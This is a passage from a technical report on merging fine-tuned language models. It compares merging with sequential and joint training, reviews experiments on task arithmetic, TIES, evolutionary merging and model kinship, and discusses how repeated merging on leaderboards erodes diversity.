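Each lineage stops training once it has its skill, so the expected total is still 20 rounds. Recombination saves elapsed time but not computation. The time saved grows with the number of skills. One lineage takes 100 rounds on average to gain ten skills, while ten parallel lineages finish in about 28.

Two developers can also save time without merging. Both try to teach their models arithmetic, and when one succeeds, the other adopts the successful model and both move on to code. Each stage then takes 5.3 rounds, or 10.5 in all, for about 21 rounds of training. This is selection among fine-tunes, and it is faster than the merge. But it only works because success in this example is a lottery in which two tickets are better than one. If each skill takes exactly ten rounds of steady work, the second developer's effort is wasted:

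| Method | Elapsed rounds, success by luck | Elapsed rounds, steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage, one skill after the other | 20 | 20 |
| Two lineages, one skill each, then a merge | 14.7 | 10 |
| Two developers on the same skill, both continuing from the first success | 10.5 | 20 |

In real training, a run improves a model gradually, but finding data and settings that work involves a good deal of luck. Merging also requires less coordination than copying. Developers who copy each other have to agree on which skill to pursue first, whereas someone can merge two finished models whose makers have never heard of each other.

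All of this assumes that the merge keeps both skills intact. If it doesn't, one parent can be taught the other skill, which takes ten more rounds. When learning a skill depends on luck, the expected time is 14.7 + 10(1 − s) rounds, where s is the probability that the merge works. This is below 20 rounds if s is above 47%, though every failed merge adds to the total training.

### Blending inheritance

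Darwin's critics raised the problem of diluted traits long before model merging existed. Fleeming Jenkin, in *The Origin of Species* (1867), a review of Darwin's book, imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. One of the million is born with twice the usual chance of surviving. That chance is still only one in fifty, so the animal will probably die young. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal, and their offspring are intermediate, with an extra advantage of ½ instead of 1. The next generation has ¼, the one after that has ⅛, and within a few more generations the advantage is negligible.

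Jenkin conceded that if all the descendants kept the trait in full, they would quickly replace the old species, but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience. Genes turned out to be inherited whole or not at all, so selection can preserve a useful variant that starts out rare. Linear averaging works the way Jenkin thought inheritance did, halving a change in each generation where only one parent has it.

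Gilestro notes that Jenkin's argument fails even under blending if the same mutation keeps recurring, because carriers then mate with other carriers. Similarly, averaging preserves a change that several fine-tuners have made independently. But merging is least needed for these changes, since each parent already has them.

Blending also uses up the differences that selection needs. If x and y are the values of a trait in two unrelated parents from a population with variance V, then

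Var[(x + y)/2] = V/2

University of Utah notes for students reading Fisher include an exercise on explaining this halving. After five generations without new variation, only about 3% of the original variance remains.

More parents don't solve the problem either. Gilestro treats a model's knowledge as a collection of items, each standing for a fact or an ability, and an item's share is the probability that a sample of the model's output contains it. A new model learns from n such samples. Suppose each of N parents independently has a rare item with probability q, and the item's share is p in any parent that has it. Whether the samples come from one randomly chosen parent or from the average of all N, the expected share in the new model is

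q × p

With more parents, it is likelier that at least one has the item, but averaging dilutes the item to match.

Averaging parents also barely changes a very rare item's chance of surviving into the new model. With q = 0.2, p = 0.001 and 100 samples, an item survives 1.90% of the time with one random parent and 1.96% with the average of five. Averaging does help common items, because they still turn up often enough after dilution for the new model to learn them. If p is 0.05, survival rises from 20% with one parent to 49% with five.

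Gilestro's proposition is about averaging models' outputs. It applies to averaging weights only by analogy, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Averaging the weights of N parents also reduces each parent's change to exactly 1/N of its size, but a model may still answer correctly with the weakened change, so this doesn't determine the value of s in the two-skill example. In some of Gilestro's tests, averages of trained specialists did beat every parent.

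### When a merge escapes the dilution

Task arithmetic avoids this dilution only when the parents share few changes, as a maths fine-tune and a medical fine-tune made directly from the same base model would. Otherwise, adding task vectors at full size also multiplies the shared changes, and scaling the sum down to correct this shrinks the separate improvements again. Sakana AI's best recipe was a compromise between averaging and adding.

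If the parents share a more recent ancestor, such as the same chat model, a partial remedy is to measure their task vectors from that model instead of the original base. This removes the chat training from both vectors, so adding them no longer doubles it. However, the person merging has to know the ancestry, and the records on Hugging Face are often too poor for that.

TIES keeps a change whole if no other parent has a surviving change at the same position, and the chance of that depends on the density and the number of parents. If large changes fall in unrelated places and each parent keeps a fraction d of its entries, the probability that none of the other N − 1 parents has kept an entry at a given position is

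(1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹

TIES keeps only the largest changes from each parent, and its density is the fraction it keeps. Suppose each parent's kept changes fall on parameters independently of the others'. At a density of 0.2, a change kept from one parent then has an 80% chance of not overlapping with any other parent's kept changes when there are two parents, and a 41% chance when there are five. At a density of 0.5, the chances are 50% and 6%. TIES therefore works best with few parents whose skills depend on a small number of large changes.

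Routing keeps every specialist intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. This is the practical form of what Gilestro calls a union, in which each item keeps the share it has in its strongest parent. In his simulations, a union retained more rare items with every added parent. But a union requires knowing which parent is strongest on each item, and routing requires storing all the specialists. Simple routing also cannot answer a question that needs two skills at once. For example, a maths problem in Japanese goes either to a model that is weak at maths or to one that tends to answer in English.

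Contradictory behaviors in the parent models are a problem for every merging method that produces a single set of weights. If one parent has learned to answer two-way questions with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model cannot match both.

### Sharing data instead of weights

Fine-tuners can also join separate gains by sharing datasets. If one developer has data that improves arithmetic and another has data that improves code, either of them can train a single model on both. Where L_A and L_B are the errors on the two datasets, each step of joint training is

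w → w − η[∇L_A(w) + ∇L_B(w)]

A single step of joint training from the base model gives exactly the same result as using task arithmetic to add two task vectors that are each one step long. The methods then diverge because joint training calculates each later step with the changes for the other skill already in place, so it can correct conflicts as they develop. Separately trained task vectors don't get this correction, since each is trained without the other's changes.

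In the two-skill example, suppose most of the ten rounds go toward finding data that works. Once both developers have succeeded, a final run on the combined data might take two more rounds, for a total of 16.7. That is slower than a merge but faster than one lineage learning the skills in turn, and it doesn't require compatible weights. In Gilestro's six-generation population, merging gave the lineages an early lead, but they finished no higher than a single model taught every skill.

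Datasets can also be reused across base models. A task vector for Mistral-7B is of little direct use to someone working with Qwen, but the dataset behind it can train either model. Developers who move to a newer base model can therefore keep their datasets, while those who recombine only weights largely have to start again.

Merging still takes less compute than joint training, which needs another full run, and it is possible when developers have published their weights but not their data.

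## What controlled comparisons of merging and fine-tuning show

In the example of two skills in two lineages, the value of a merge depended on s, the probability that it keeps both skills. Experiments on real models give some idea of how much a merge keeps, but how well it appears to do depends on what researchers compare it with. A merge can fairly easily get a higher average score than any of its parents, but matching each parent at that parent's own speciality is harder. Researchers have rarely compared merges with a single model trained as much as all the parents combined.

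### Merging three specialists

Gilestro trained three specialists from the same 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic. Each specialist was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Every model was tested on all three task families, and a program marked the answers. The merge of the three specialists averaged 0.65 over five training runs, and the best specialist averaged 0.59. With a 7-billion-parameter base, the merge averaged 0.87 against 0.81 and scored higher in all three runs. With SmolLM2, an unrelated model from another laboratory, the merge scored higher in all five runs, averaging 0.66 against 0.61.

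These scores favor breadth over specialization. For example, a specialist that scored 0.9 on its own family and 0.3 on the other two would score 0.5 overall, so a merge that scored 0.6 on every family would beat it despite being much worse at the specialist's own task. The SmolLM2 merge had its largest advantage on the weakest family, where it scored 0.32 and the best specialist scored 0.13. The choice of operator also mattered a little. At the smallest size, TIES clearly beat the best specialist (p = 0.006), while plain averaging won four of the five runs, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.09).

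Comparing merging with routing, which keeps the specialists separate, is a stricter test. On a harder set of tasks, the average of the 7-billion-parameter specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, and routing scored 0.50. On SmolLM2, the average fell to 0.17, below the best specialist in every run, and routing scored 0.33. Gilestro explains the difference between easy and hard tasks by headroom, the gap between the average's score and what the specialists could score if each question reached the right one. The 7-billion-parameter average had a perfect score on two of the three easy families. The base model could already do those tasks, so diluting the specialists' changes did no harm. However, Gilestro's router always had the correct task family for each question, and real questions aren't labeled that way.

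*Are we Merging the Right Models?* gives a second estimate of what a merge loses. It describes merges of five LoRA specialists made from Qwen3.5 models, each specialist having stopped training when its error on held-out examples was lowest. The table compares merges by task arithmetic with the specialists, each tested only in its own field, on the average of maths, code, instruction following and multilingual questions:

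| Base model size | Specialists, each in its own field | One merged model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| 2B | 42.2 | 39.6 |
| 4B | 59.2 | 58.2 |

The paper also lists a "best" merge at 4B with an average of 62.3, above the specialists. That average combines the scores from whichever training length worked best in each of the four fields, so no single merged model reached it.

Selecting among merges can recover some of the loss. Gilestro merged the same specialists many times in random proportions and kept the merge that did best on held-out questions. On hard tasks, the selected merge beat a blend with preset proportions in every run, including one where the preset blend failed badly.

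Gilestro's paper is a single-author preprint with three to five runs per experiment. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction, so independent replication matters more than usual.

### Parents that give contradictory answers

To find out what makes merges fail, Gilestro built pairs of models that differed in known ways. He started with small image classifiers, reordering and rescaling their hidden units to match before averaging. This cut the error barrier from 0.04 to 0.001 for two networks trained on the same task from different random starts, but left it at about 0.50 for two networks that had learned contradictory labels for the same images. As he raised the share of relabelled classes, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

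Networks that had diverged only through separate training merged well. Gilestro trained each network in a pair separately on classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared training. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone. Averaging the two produced a network that scored 0.955, however long they had trained apart.

He then ran a similar test on language models. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for answering questions such as "sort this list", which don't specify a direction. When all of this training conflicted, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25.

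Some of that loss is unavoidable, because one model can't satisfy both conventions. If the parents contradict each other on a share c of the questions, the merged model's accuracy, averaged over the two conventions, is at most

1 − c/2

The parents in the sorting test got only about 24% right by their own conventions. A copy of one parent would therefore score about 24% by that parent's convention and close to zero by the other's, an average of about 12%. The three merges averaged 10%. If Gilestro scored them against both conventions equally, they did little worse than a copy of either parent would have, and most of the loss came from the conflict between the parents' conventions.

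Community fine-tunes could easily conflict in this way. One developer may train a base model to give only the final answer, while another may train the same model to write out its working first. Each version works well alone, but the merged model ends up with some mixture of the two behaviors.

### How long to train the parents

Gilestro trained pairs of language-model specialists on different tasks and merged each pair. As the separate training increased from 1 to 12 passes through the data, the merged models' accuracy on those tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95. He concludes that merges break when the models have conflicting conventions, not merely because they have diverged.

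Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found the opposite for most merge methods. They fine-tuned a vision model on eight image tasks and T5, a language model, on seven language tasks, for anything from 2 to 2,048 steps, and then merged all the models that had trained for the same time. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* reports a similar experiment on the Qwen3.5 specialists, with training from a quarter of the individually best length to five times that length. A selection of the results, in per cent accuracy, shows how much depends on the merge method:

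| Parents | Merge method | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all weights trained | Average | 65.2 (1,024 steps) | 65.0 (2,048 steps) |
| T5, all weights trained | Task arithmetic | 73.7 (256 steps) | 70.1 (2,048 steps) |
| T5, all weights trained | TIES | 75.7 (256 steps) | 72.2 (2,048 steps) |
| Vision model, LoRA | Average | 65.4 (128 steps) | 60.3 (2,048 steps) |
| Vision model, LoRA | TIES | 66.9 (128 steps) | 50.7 (2,048 steps) |
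| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA, maths only | Average | 64.8 (0.25 × best length) | 20.3 (5 × best length) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA, maths only | TIES | 60.3 (0.25 × best length) | 66.7 (3 × best length) |

Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to memorisation. After the first 100 steps on the image tasks, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining error, so later training went mostly into learning unusual or mislabelled cases one by one. To measure this, the researchers trained 40 networks per task, leaving different examples out of each. For an example x and a training time t, the memorisation score is

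mem(x, t) = average confidence in the right answer with x in the training data − the same average without x

The score stayed near zero for easy examples but rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for the hardest. The weight changes that store hard examples are useful for little else and tend to conflict with other models' changes. Merging erased much of what the late training had added, and the hardest 30% of examples made up over half of those that the merged models forgot. But leaving hard examples out of training altogether made the merged models worse, so some of what models learn from them is useful.

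Both studies found that averaging works less well when LoRA specialists train for too long, but their results for TIES differ. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* attributes the difference to its larger models and larger adapters. Horoi and colleagues also found that larger adapters reduced the harm from long training. The proposed explanation for the Qwen results is that TIES discards small and conflicting changes, which removes much of the noise that long training adds.

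Dilution can't explain the collapse of the Qwen average in mathematics. It would only pull the result towards the base model, which scored 61.6 on the same test, yet the average scored 20.3. One possible cause lies in how LoRA stores a change, as the product BA of two thin matrices. Averaging the matrices of two specialists separately gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

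The last two terms are changes that neither specialist learned, and they grow as training enlarges the matrices. Horoi and colleagues advise against merging the matrices separately for a related reason, and merged their products instead. If the Qwen averages were computed from the separate matrices, that could explain part of the collapse.

Gilestro's different result probably reflects his choice of tasks. A program generated his puzzles, so the training data contained few odd or mislabelled examples to memorise. He also merged two parents at a time, whereas Horoi and colleagues merged seven or eight. But his conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In the vision experiments, every task had its own output layer, so the parents' answers could not conflict as those of his sorting specialists did. Long LoRA training still lowered the TIES merge's score by 16 points.

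Leaderboards rank models by their own scores, which can favor parents that merge poorly. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the T5 specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks, while nearly every kind of merge made from them got worse. Choosing the higher-scoring version of each parent would usually have produced a worse merge. Horoi and colleagues suggest that developers also publish an earlier checkpoint, saved around when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. When they stopped training each T5 specialist at such a point, after 269 steps on average, the TIES merge reached 77.0%, almost five points above the merge of fully trained specialists. This also took about an eighth of the training.

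### Predicting a bad merge from the parents' answers

If contradictory answers cause much of the damage, the parents' answers should reveal it before anyone makes the merge. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of LoRA specialists, from thirteen training set-ups with three runs each. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained longer on different tasks, and some had trained on the same questions with the same answers. For two equally weighted tasks, he measured the damage as

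penalty = ½(a₁ + a₂) − ½(m₁ + m₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are each parent's accuracy on its own task and m₁ and m₂ are the merged model's accuracies on those tasks. He also put the same questions to both parents and counted how often they disagreed. The rank correlation between disagreement and penalty was 0.45. It was still 0.35 to 0.40 when he predicted each set-up from the others. Squaring 0.45 gives about 0.2, so disagreement accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in how the pairs ranked. Counting only confident disagreements, which he had expected to work better, raised the correlation to just 0.46.

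The similarity of the parents' weight changes barely predicted merge quality, with a correlation of 0.03. In an earlier set of pairs, it had looked like the best predictor, at 0.60, with more similar parents producing worse merges. Those pairs varied only in conflict and length of training, and the conflicting parents had trained on the same questions, which made their weight changes similar. The correlation disappeared once Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without conflicting. Other tests of weight similarity could produce the same error if they only use pairs where shared data and conflict occur together.

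With 39 pairs, the differences between the six predictors he tried were not statistically significant, so the advantage of comparing answers over comparing weights is tentative. Comparing answers would take little compute, though. After running each of the 20 models from which AutoMerger drew its parents on the questions once, anyone could compare all 190 possible pairs without merging any of them.

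### Merging arbitrary fine-tunes from Hugging Face

Gilestro's specialists were made for merging, with clearly separate skills. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested conditions closer to those on Hugging Face. They took twelve published fine-tunes of each of four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The fine-tunes include models for home automation, finance, Italian and theorem proving, and several with their refusals removed. For each base model, they drew 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes and merged each set, then merged all twelve. They tested every model on sixteen standard benchmarks.

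This report has not yet described four of the six merging methods. Model Stock averages the fine-tunes, then moves the result back towards the base model, and moves it further if the fine-tunes differ a lot. TSV-Merge and Iso-C break the weight changes in each layer into separate directions and rebalance them. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions, and Hitit and colleagues applied it to task arithmetic and TIES. The table gives the percentage of merges that beat the base model, averaged over the four base models, with the mean change in accuracy in percentage points.

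| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% (−0.02) | 88% (+0.50) | 100% (+1.02) |
| Model Stock | 53% (+0.02) | 77% (+0.06) | 100% (+0.13) |
| TIES | 78% (+0.11) | 85% (+0.14) | 75% (+0.13) |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% (−4.52) | 58% (−2.55) | 100% (+1.07) |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72% (+0.06) | 84% (+0.22) | 100% (+0.36) |
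| TSV-Merge | 22% (−1.41) | 22% (−1.75) | 0% (−2.36) |
| Iso-C | 33% (−0.47) | 30% (−1.23) | 0% (−5.36) |

The column for twelve parents is based on one merge per base model, so 75% means three out of four. Even with ten parents, any two sets share at least eight models.

Only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average all of them together scored 1.11 points below it. This makes merge gain, the offspring's score minus the mean of its parents' scores, misleading here, because returning the unchanged base model would give a merge gain of 1.11 points. With twelve parents, task arithmetic beat the base model by 1.02 points, so its merge gain is 2.13. Model Stock's merge gain is 1.24, and nearly all of it comes from undoing the harm that fine-tuning did to general performance.

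Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best individual fine-tune, including 70% of the time with four parents and on three of the four base models with twelve parents. This is doubtful, because the same table shows nine of the twelve Qwen3 4B fine-tunes, eight of the Qwen3 8B ones and two for each Llama model scoring above the supposed best, which is impossible. The reference model therefore cannot have been the best fine-tune, and for Qwen it was a rather poor one. The negative result for Llama 3.1 8B still holds, because no merge of four or more models beat even the reference, and the true best fine-tune scored higher. The study doesn't compare the other methods with the best parent in this way, so it is unknown how often its merges beat all their parents.

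The gains from task arithmetic may come from a small improvement that the fine-tunes share, rather than from combining separate skills. The published formula adds the task vectors at full size, but Hitit and colleagues describe the method as in effect averaging them, and the merged models stayed close to the base even with twelve parents. Averaging twelve task vectors mostly preserves what the fine-tunes have in common, so the shared improvement may show up once the damage specific to each fine-tune cancels out.

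TIES had little chance to do better because Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each model's changes and then multiplied the result by 0.1, which left the merged model very close to the base. They chose these settings after trying others, but the comparison still reflects the strength of the merge as much as the rule for combining changes.

The benchmarks were also poorly suited to detecting combined skills, because they mostly test general knowledge, common sense and reasoning, and include no programming or instruction-following tests. A theorem prover merged with a finance model might keep both skills without scoring any higher. In a separate experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged specialists in mathematics and medicine, and the joint merge did almost as well in each field as merges made within that field. That fits Gilestro's finding that specialists with separate skills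 merge well. The results on arbitrary fine-tunes are evidence that random merging brings small improvements in general ability if enough models are merged.

### Removing crossover from an evolving population

Another way to measure what recombination adds is to run an evolving population with and without it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, using a system called GENOME. They trained ten LoRA specialists from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and mixed random pairs of them to make a starting population of ten. The population then evolved for ten rounds to score highly on 200 questions from one benchmark at a time.

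Crossover in GENOME blends two parents in proportion to their fitness, f₁ and f₂:

w_child = t·w₁ + (1 − t)·w₂, with t = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)

Parents that score 50 and 40 contribute 56% and 44%, so the child is close to a plain average. Mutation adds random noise:

w′ = w + m ⊙ E, with E drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001

The mask m selects a fifth of the weights at random, and each model has a 30% chance of mutating in a round. The noise is closer to biological mutation than fine-tuning is, because it has no preferred direction. The fittest models survive automatically, and roulette-wheel selection fills the remaining places.

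The experiment that removed each part used an extended version, GENOME+. It also adjusts each model using information from the best and worst models in the population, a step called succession, and combines the top three models' answers at the end.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete GENOME+ | 30.98 | 51.24 | 47.06 |
| Without crossover | 30.32 | 48.86 | 45.10 |
| Without mutation | 29.72 | 49.51 | 43.90 |
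| Without the initial mixing | 29.72 | 46.02 | 42.70 |
| Without succession | 28.76 | 50.15 | 40.22 |
| With random selection | 26.77 | 44.96 | 38.50 |

Removing crossover lowered scores by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 for removing mutation and 6.4 for replacing selection with random choice, so selection mattered most. But the run without crossover still included recombination, because the starting models were already mixtures of two specialists and succession still passed information between models. Removing crossover also leaves fewer new models to choose from in each round, so part of the loss may come from a smaller search. A cleaner test would start with unmixed specialists, allow only changes to single models, and try as many candidates as the complete system does.

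Zhang and colleagues did compare GENOME with joint training. They trained one LoRA model on all ten specialists' data, and GENOME beat it on all twelve benchmarks. But the jointly trained model scored 13.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and 25.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro. These scores suggest that it often answered in a form the marking program didn't accept. GENOME also used 200 labelled questions from each benchmark for selection, while the jointly trained model was not adapted to the benchmarks. The results table has problems too, since four of the methods have identical scores on two different benchmarks, MGSM and BBH. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that evolution by merging beats joint training.

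### Comparisons with equal training

A merge of three specialists draws on two more training runs than its best parent does, so when the merge scores higher, the extra training could be the reason. Two controls would help separate the effect of extra training from the effect of merging. One compares the merge with a model trained on the pooled data, and the other gives both sides the same total amount of training.

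| Experiment | Joint training on the same skills | Equal total training |
|---|---|---|
| Gilestro, three specialists | No | No |
| Gilestro, six skills over six generations | One model taught every skill | No, the merging population had more |
| Hitit and colleagues | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but with scores below chance on MMLU | Similar data, but only GENOME used the extra 200 questions |
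| Horoi and colleagues | No | No |
| *Are we Merging the Right Models?* | No | No |

Gilestro's six-generation population has the most informative control. Three lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, with some practice on old skills to prevent forgetting. Lineages that merged only when merging raised their score finished at 0.79. Lineages that never merged finished at 0.80, as did a single model taught all six skills, even though the population went through three training programmes and the single model only one. However, merging had little to add by the end, because every lineage had learned every skill from its own training.

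Sakana AI's fine-tuning control in the Japanese mathematics experiment was narrower, because no single model was trained on all the data used to train the three parent models.

None of these experiments directly compares recombination with selection among fine-tunes. If three specialists train for 1,000 steps each, a fair test would compare their merge with one model trained for 3,000 steps on all three datasets, and with the best of three models trained for 1,000 steps each on the pooled data. It would use the same number of test questions to choose the winner on each side. Until someone runs such a test on ordinary language tasks, it remains unproved that merging makes better use of a given amount of training.

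The missing control matters less to a hobbyist who downloads the parent models, because other people have already paid to train them. A merge that beats the best available parent is a gain for that person, even if joint training could have done as well.

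## Repeated merging and the loss of diversity

Many people merged two good models, then merged the result with another model from the top of the leaderboard, and repeated this for a dozen generations or more. Merging helps only if the parents differ, and each round of averaging makes the next parents more alike.

### Why the differences run out

If a population starts from three founders, A, B and C, every model that repeated averaging can produce has the form

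δ = aδA + bδB + cδC, with a, b and c at least 0 and a + b + c = 1

All the descendants lie inside a triangle with the three founders at its corners, no matter how many generations of merging follow. A descendant can still score higher than every founder, but a single merge of the three founders in the right proportions would produce the same model as ten generations of averaging.

The descendants also crowd towards the middle. Suppose the three task vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, so that their cosine similarity is 0. Someone merges every pair in equal parts, keeps only the offspring, and repeats:

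| Generation | One model's shares of A, B and C | Similarity of any two models |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.83 |
| 3 | ⅜, ⅜, ¼ | 0.95 |

By the third generation there is little variation left to combine. Selection by average score can reduce it further by removing a founder altogether, along with any ability that only that founder had. Popular parents also reduce variation, because when many people merge the top model with different partners, the offspring are half-siblings, and the best of them are the likely parents of the next round.

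### The ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, measured this convergence in models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They define the kinship r of two models as the similarity of their task vectors, and the kinship of n models as the average over all pairs:

r = sim(δ₁, δ₂) for two models

r = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

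They tried Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance for sim, and the three gave similar results. The kinship values below are Pearson correlations unless stated otherwise. A value near 0 means the two models differ from the base model in unrelated ways, and 1 means their differences follow the same pattern.

Their main example is YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which AutoMerger made with SLERP. Labonne (2024), in *YamshadowExperiment28-7B*, described it as the best 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard on 8 April 2024, and warned that its rank was probably a sign of overfitting to the benchmarks. According to *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, one of its two parents was also AutoMerger's work. Hu and colleagues rebuilt the family tree from the models' description pages and followed its two longest branches, one of 14 merges and one of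 12. A selection of these merges, with each offspring's average over the leaderboard's six benchmarks:

| Merge | Kinship of parents | Merge gain | Offspring's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, 1st | 0.82 | +0.55 | 73.63 |
| Path 1, 2nd | 0.81 | +1.01 | 74.74 |
| Path 1, 4th | 0.90 | −0.69 | 73.32 |
| Path 1, 9th | 0.96 | +0.07 | 76.58 |
| Path 1, 11th | 0.99 | +0.11 | 76.68 |
| Path 2, 1st | 0.02 | +2.89 | 72.25 |
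| Path 2, 9th | 0.83 | +0.29 | 76.50 |
| Both paths, third from last | 0.93 | −0.02 | 76.64 |
| Both paths, second from last | 0.97 | −0.02 | 76.60 |
| Both paths, last | 0.98 | +0.25 | 76.86 |

Hu and colleagues divide each path into an improving stage, in which scores rise quickly, and a saturation stage, in which further merges add little. They report an average improvement of only 0.57 points for 5 of the 14 merges on the first path and 0.36 for 3 of the 12 on the second. Their tables, however, give a smaller average merge gain: 0.06 for the last five merges on the first path and 0.07 for the last three on the second. The reported averages match the total rise in score late in each path, from 76.29 to 76.86 and from 76.50 to 76.86.

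The two paths also share their last three merges, so they are not independent examples of saturation. Further back, both include Marcoroni-7B-v3, NeuralBeagle14-7B, Turdus and apparently MBX-7B. One fine-tune, Experiment28, was a parent of both the eleventh merge and the last on the first path. If every merge on that path were an equal blend, Experiment28 would make up at least 9/16 of the final model.

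To see whether this was typical, Hu and colleagues compared three groups of five models. Kinship was lowest among ordinary fine-tunes, higher among models scoring around 73, and close to 1 among the top models. Two parents chosen from the top of the list were therefore likely to be close relatives.

Part of the rise during the improving stage came from merging with better partners rather than from combining skills. The eighth merge on the first path raised the lineage's score from 75.52 to 76.29, with a merge gain of 0.38. These figures imply that the partner, NeuTrixOmniBe, already scored about 76.30, so the offspring was no better than the partner. By the same calculation, the ninth and tenth merges scored below their new partners. The lineage was catching up with good models made elsewhere, and it stopped improving once its score matched the best of them.

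### How well kinship predicts merge gain

Across the merges that Hu and colleagues analysed, closer relatives tended to gain less from merging. The correlation between kinship and merge gain was −0.50, which falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063). Using cosine similarity instead gives −0.45 (p = 0.098). The correlation is stronger with the absolute size of the gain (−0.59, p = 0.023), but that result follows almost from geometry alone, since a merge of two nearly identical models has to score about the same as they do.

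The analysis also seems to use fewer merges than the paper lists. The paper lists 37, but a correlation of −0.50 over 37 merges would have a p-value of about 0.002, and the reported p-value fits a sample of 14 or 15. The 14 merges of the first path alone give correlations of −0.51 for kinship and −0.45 for cosine similarity, so the analysis seems to include only that lineage. Kinship and scores both rose over time in that lineage, so anything else that made late merges less productive, such as benchmarks with little room left for improvement, would have produced the same correlation.

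Saturation only loosely resembles inbreeding depression, to which Hu and colleagues compare it. Inbred animals are often less healthy than their parents because they inherit the same harmful gene variant from both. Merging closely related models mostly produces a model like existing ones, which wastes effort but does no damage. Merging distantly related models is riskier. The best merge in the list, with a gain of 2.89, had parents with a kinship of 0.02, while a merge of YugoGPT and AlphaMonarch-7B scored 5.96 points below its parents' mean.

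### Greedy and kinship-guided merging

Hu and colleagues then repeatedly merged models themselves, starting from three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. MetaMath is strong at arithmetic, OpenChat has the best overall average, and Mistral's own Instruct model is far ahead on TruthfulQA. The greedy method merges every pair of these models, scores the merged models on Winogrande, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and keeps the three models with the highest average scores from all generations so far. It repeats the process with those three until the top three no longer change.

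The kinship-guided method adds one exploratory merge to each generation. It merges the best model with the candidate least related to it, even if that candidate scores poorly.

| Method | Merges made | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 12 | 68.55 |
| Greedy | 11 | 68.72 |
| Greedy with kinship | 19 | 69.13 |

The greedy run found its best model in the second generation and never improved on it. By then, Instruct was no longer among the parents. It had the lowest average of the founders and its offspring scored poorly, so the top three were OpenChat and two merges of OpenChat with MetaMath. The kinship-guided run brought Instruct back through a merge of all three founders. Its best model reflects this, scoring 54.9 on TruthfulQA, compared with 50.9 for the greedy winner, and slightly lower on the other two tests.

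That account of how selection on an average score loses an ability, and how a deliberate search for distant partners can recover it, is believable. The size of the benefit is much less certain. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a score of 73% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which alone contributes 0.4 points to the uncertainty of a three-test average, while the whole gap between the two methods is 0.41. Testing both models on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, but the kinship run also had 19 chances to produce a high score instead of 11, and its organisers stopped it once it was ahead. Two further trials also favoured the kinship method, with best scores of 48.47 against 47.34 when a programming test replaced Winogrande, and 53.4 against 53.2 with fine-tunes of Llama 2.

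Kinship predicted the results of individual merges poorly in the main experiment. The largest gain, 2.16 points, came from merging OpenChat with its own offspring, a pair with a kinship of 0.93. Two merges with kinships of 0.57 and 0.58 each lost almost four points. Hu and colleagues suggest stopping when kinship among the top models exceeds 0.9, which they say reduces the time needed by about 30% with negligible loss. In this run, the rule would have been safe only if applied after the merge at 0.93.

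### Six generations with and without merging

Unlike any of these runs, Gilestro's six-generation experiment includes a population that evolves without merging. Its three lineages start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and each stores what it learns in a LoRA adapter. In every generation, each lineage's inherited adapter is trained further on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of old ones. The skills include science questions, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each lineage learns the same six skills in a different order, so its merge partners have skills it lacks in early generations but not in late ones.

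Gilestro repeated the experiment under several rules for merging, with three training runs each. When lineages merged, he tried three mixing proportions and kept the one that did best on 20 validation questions per skill. The final accuracy is the average over all six skills, measured on separate questions:

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the offspring beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
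| Always merge up to generation 2, then never | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |
| Always merge with another lineage, practising old skills on self-generated examples | 0.31 |

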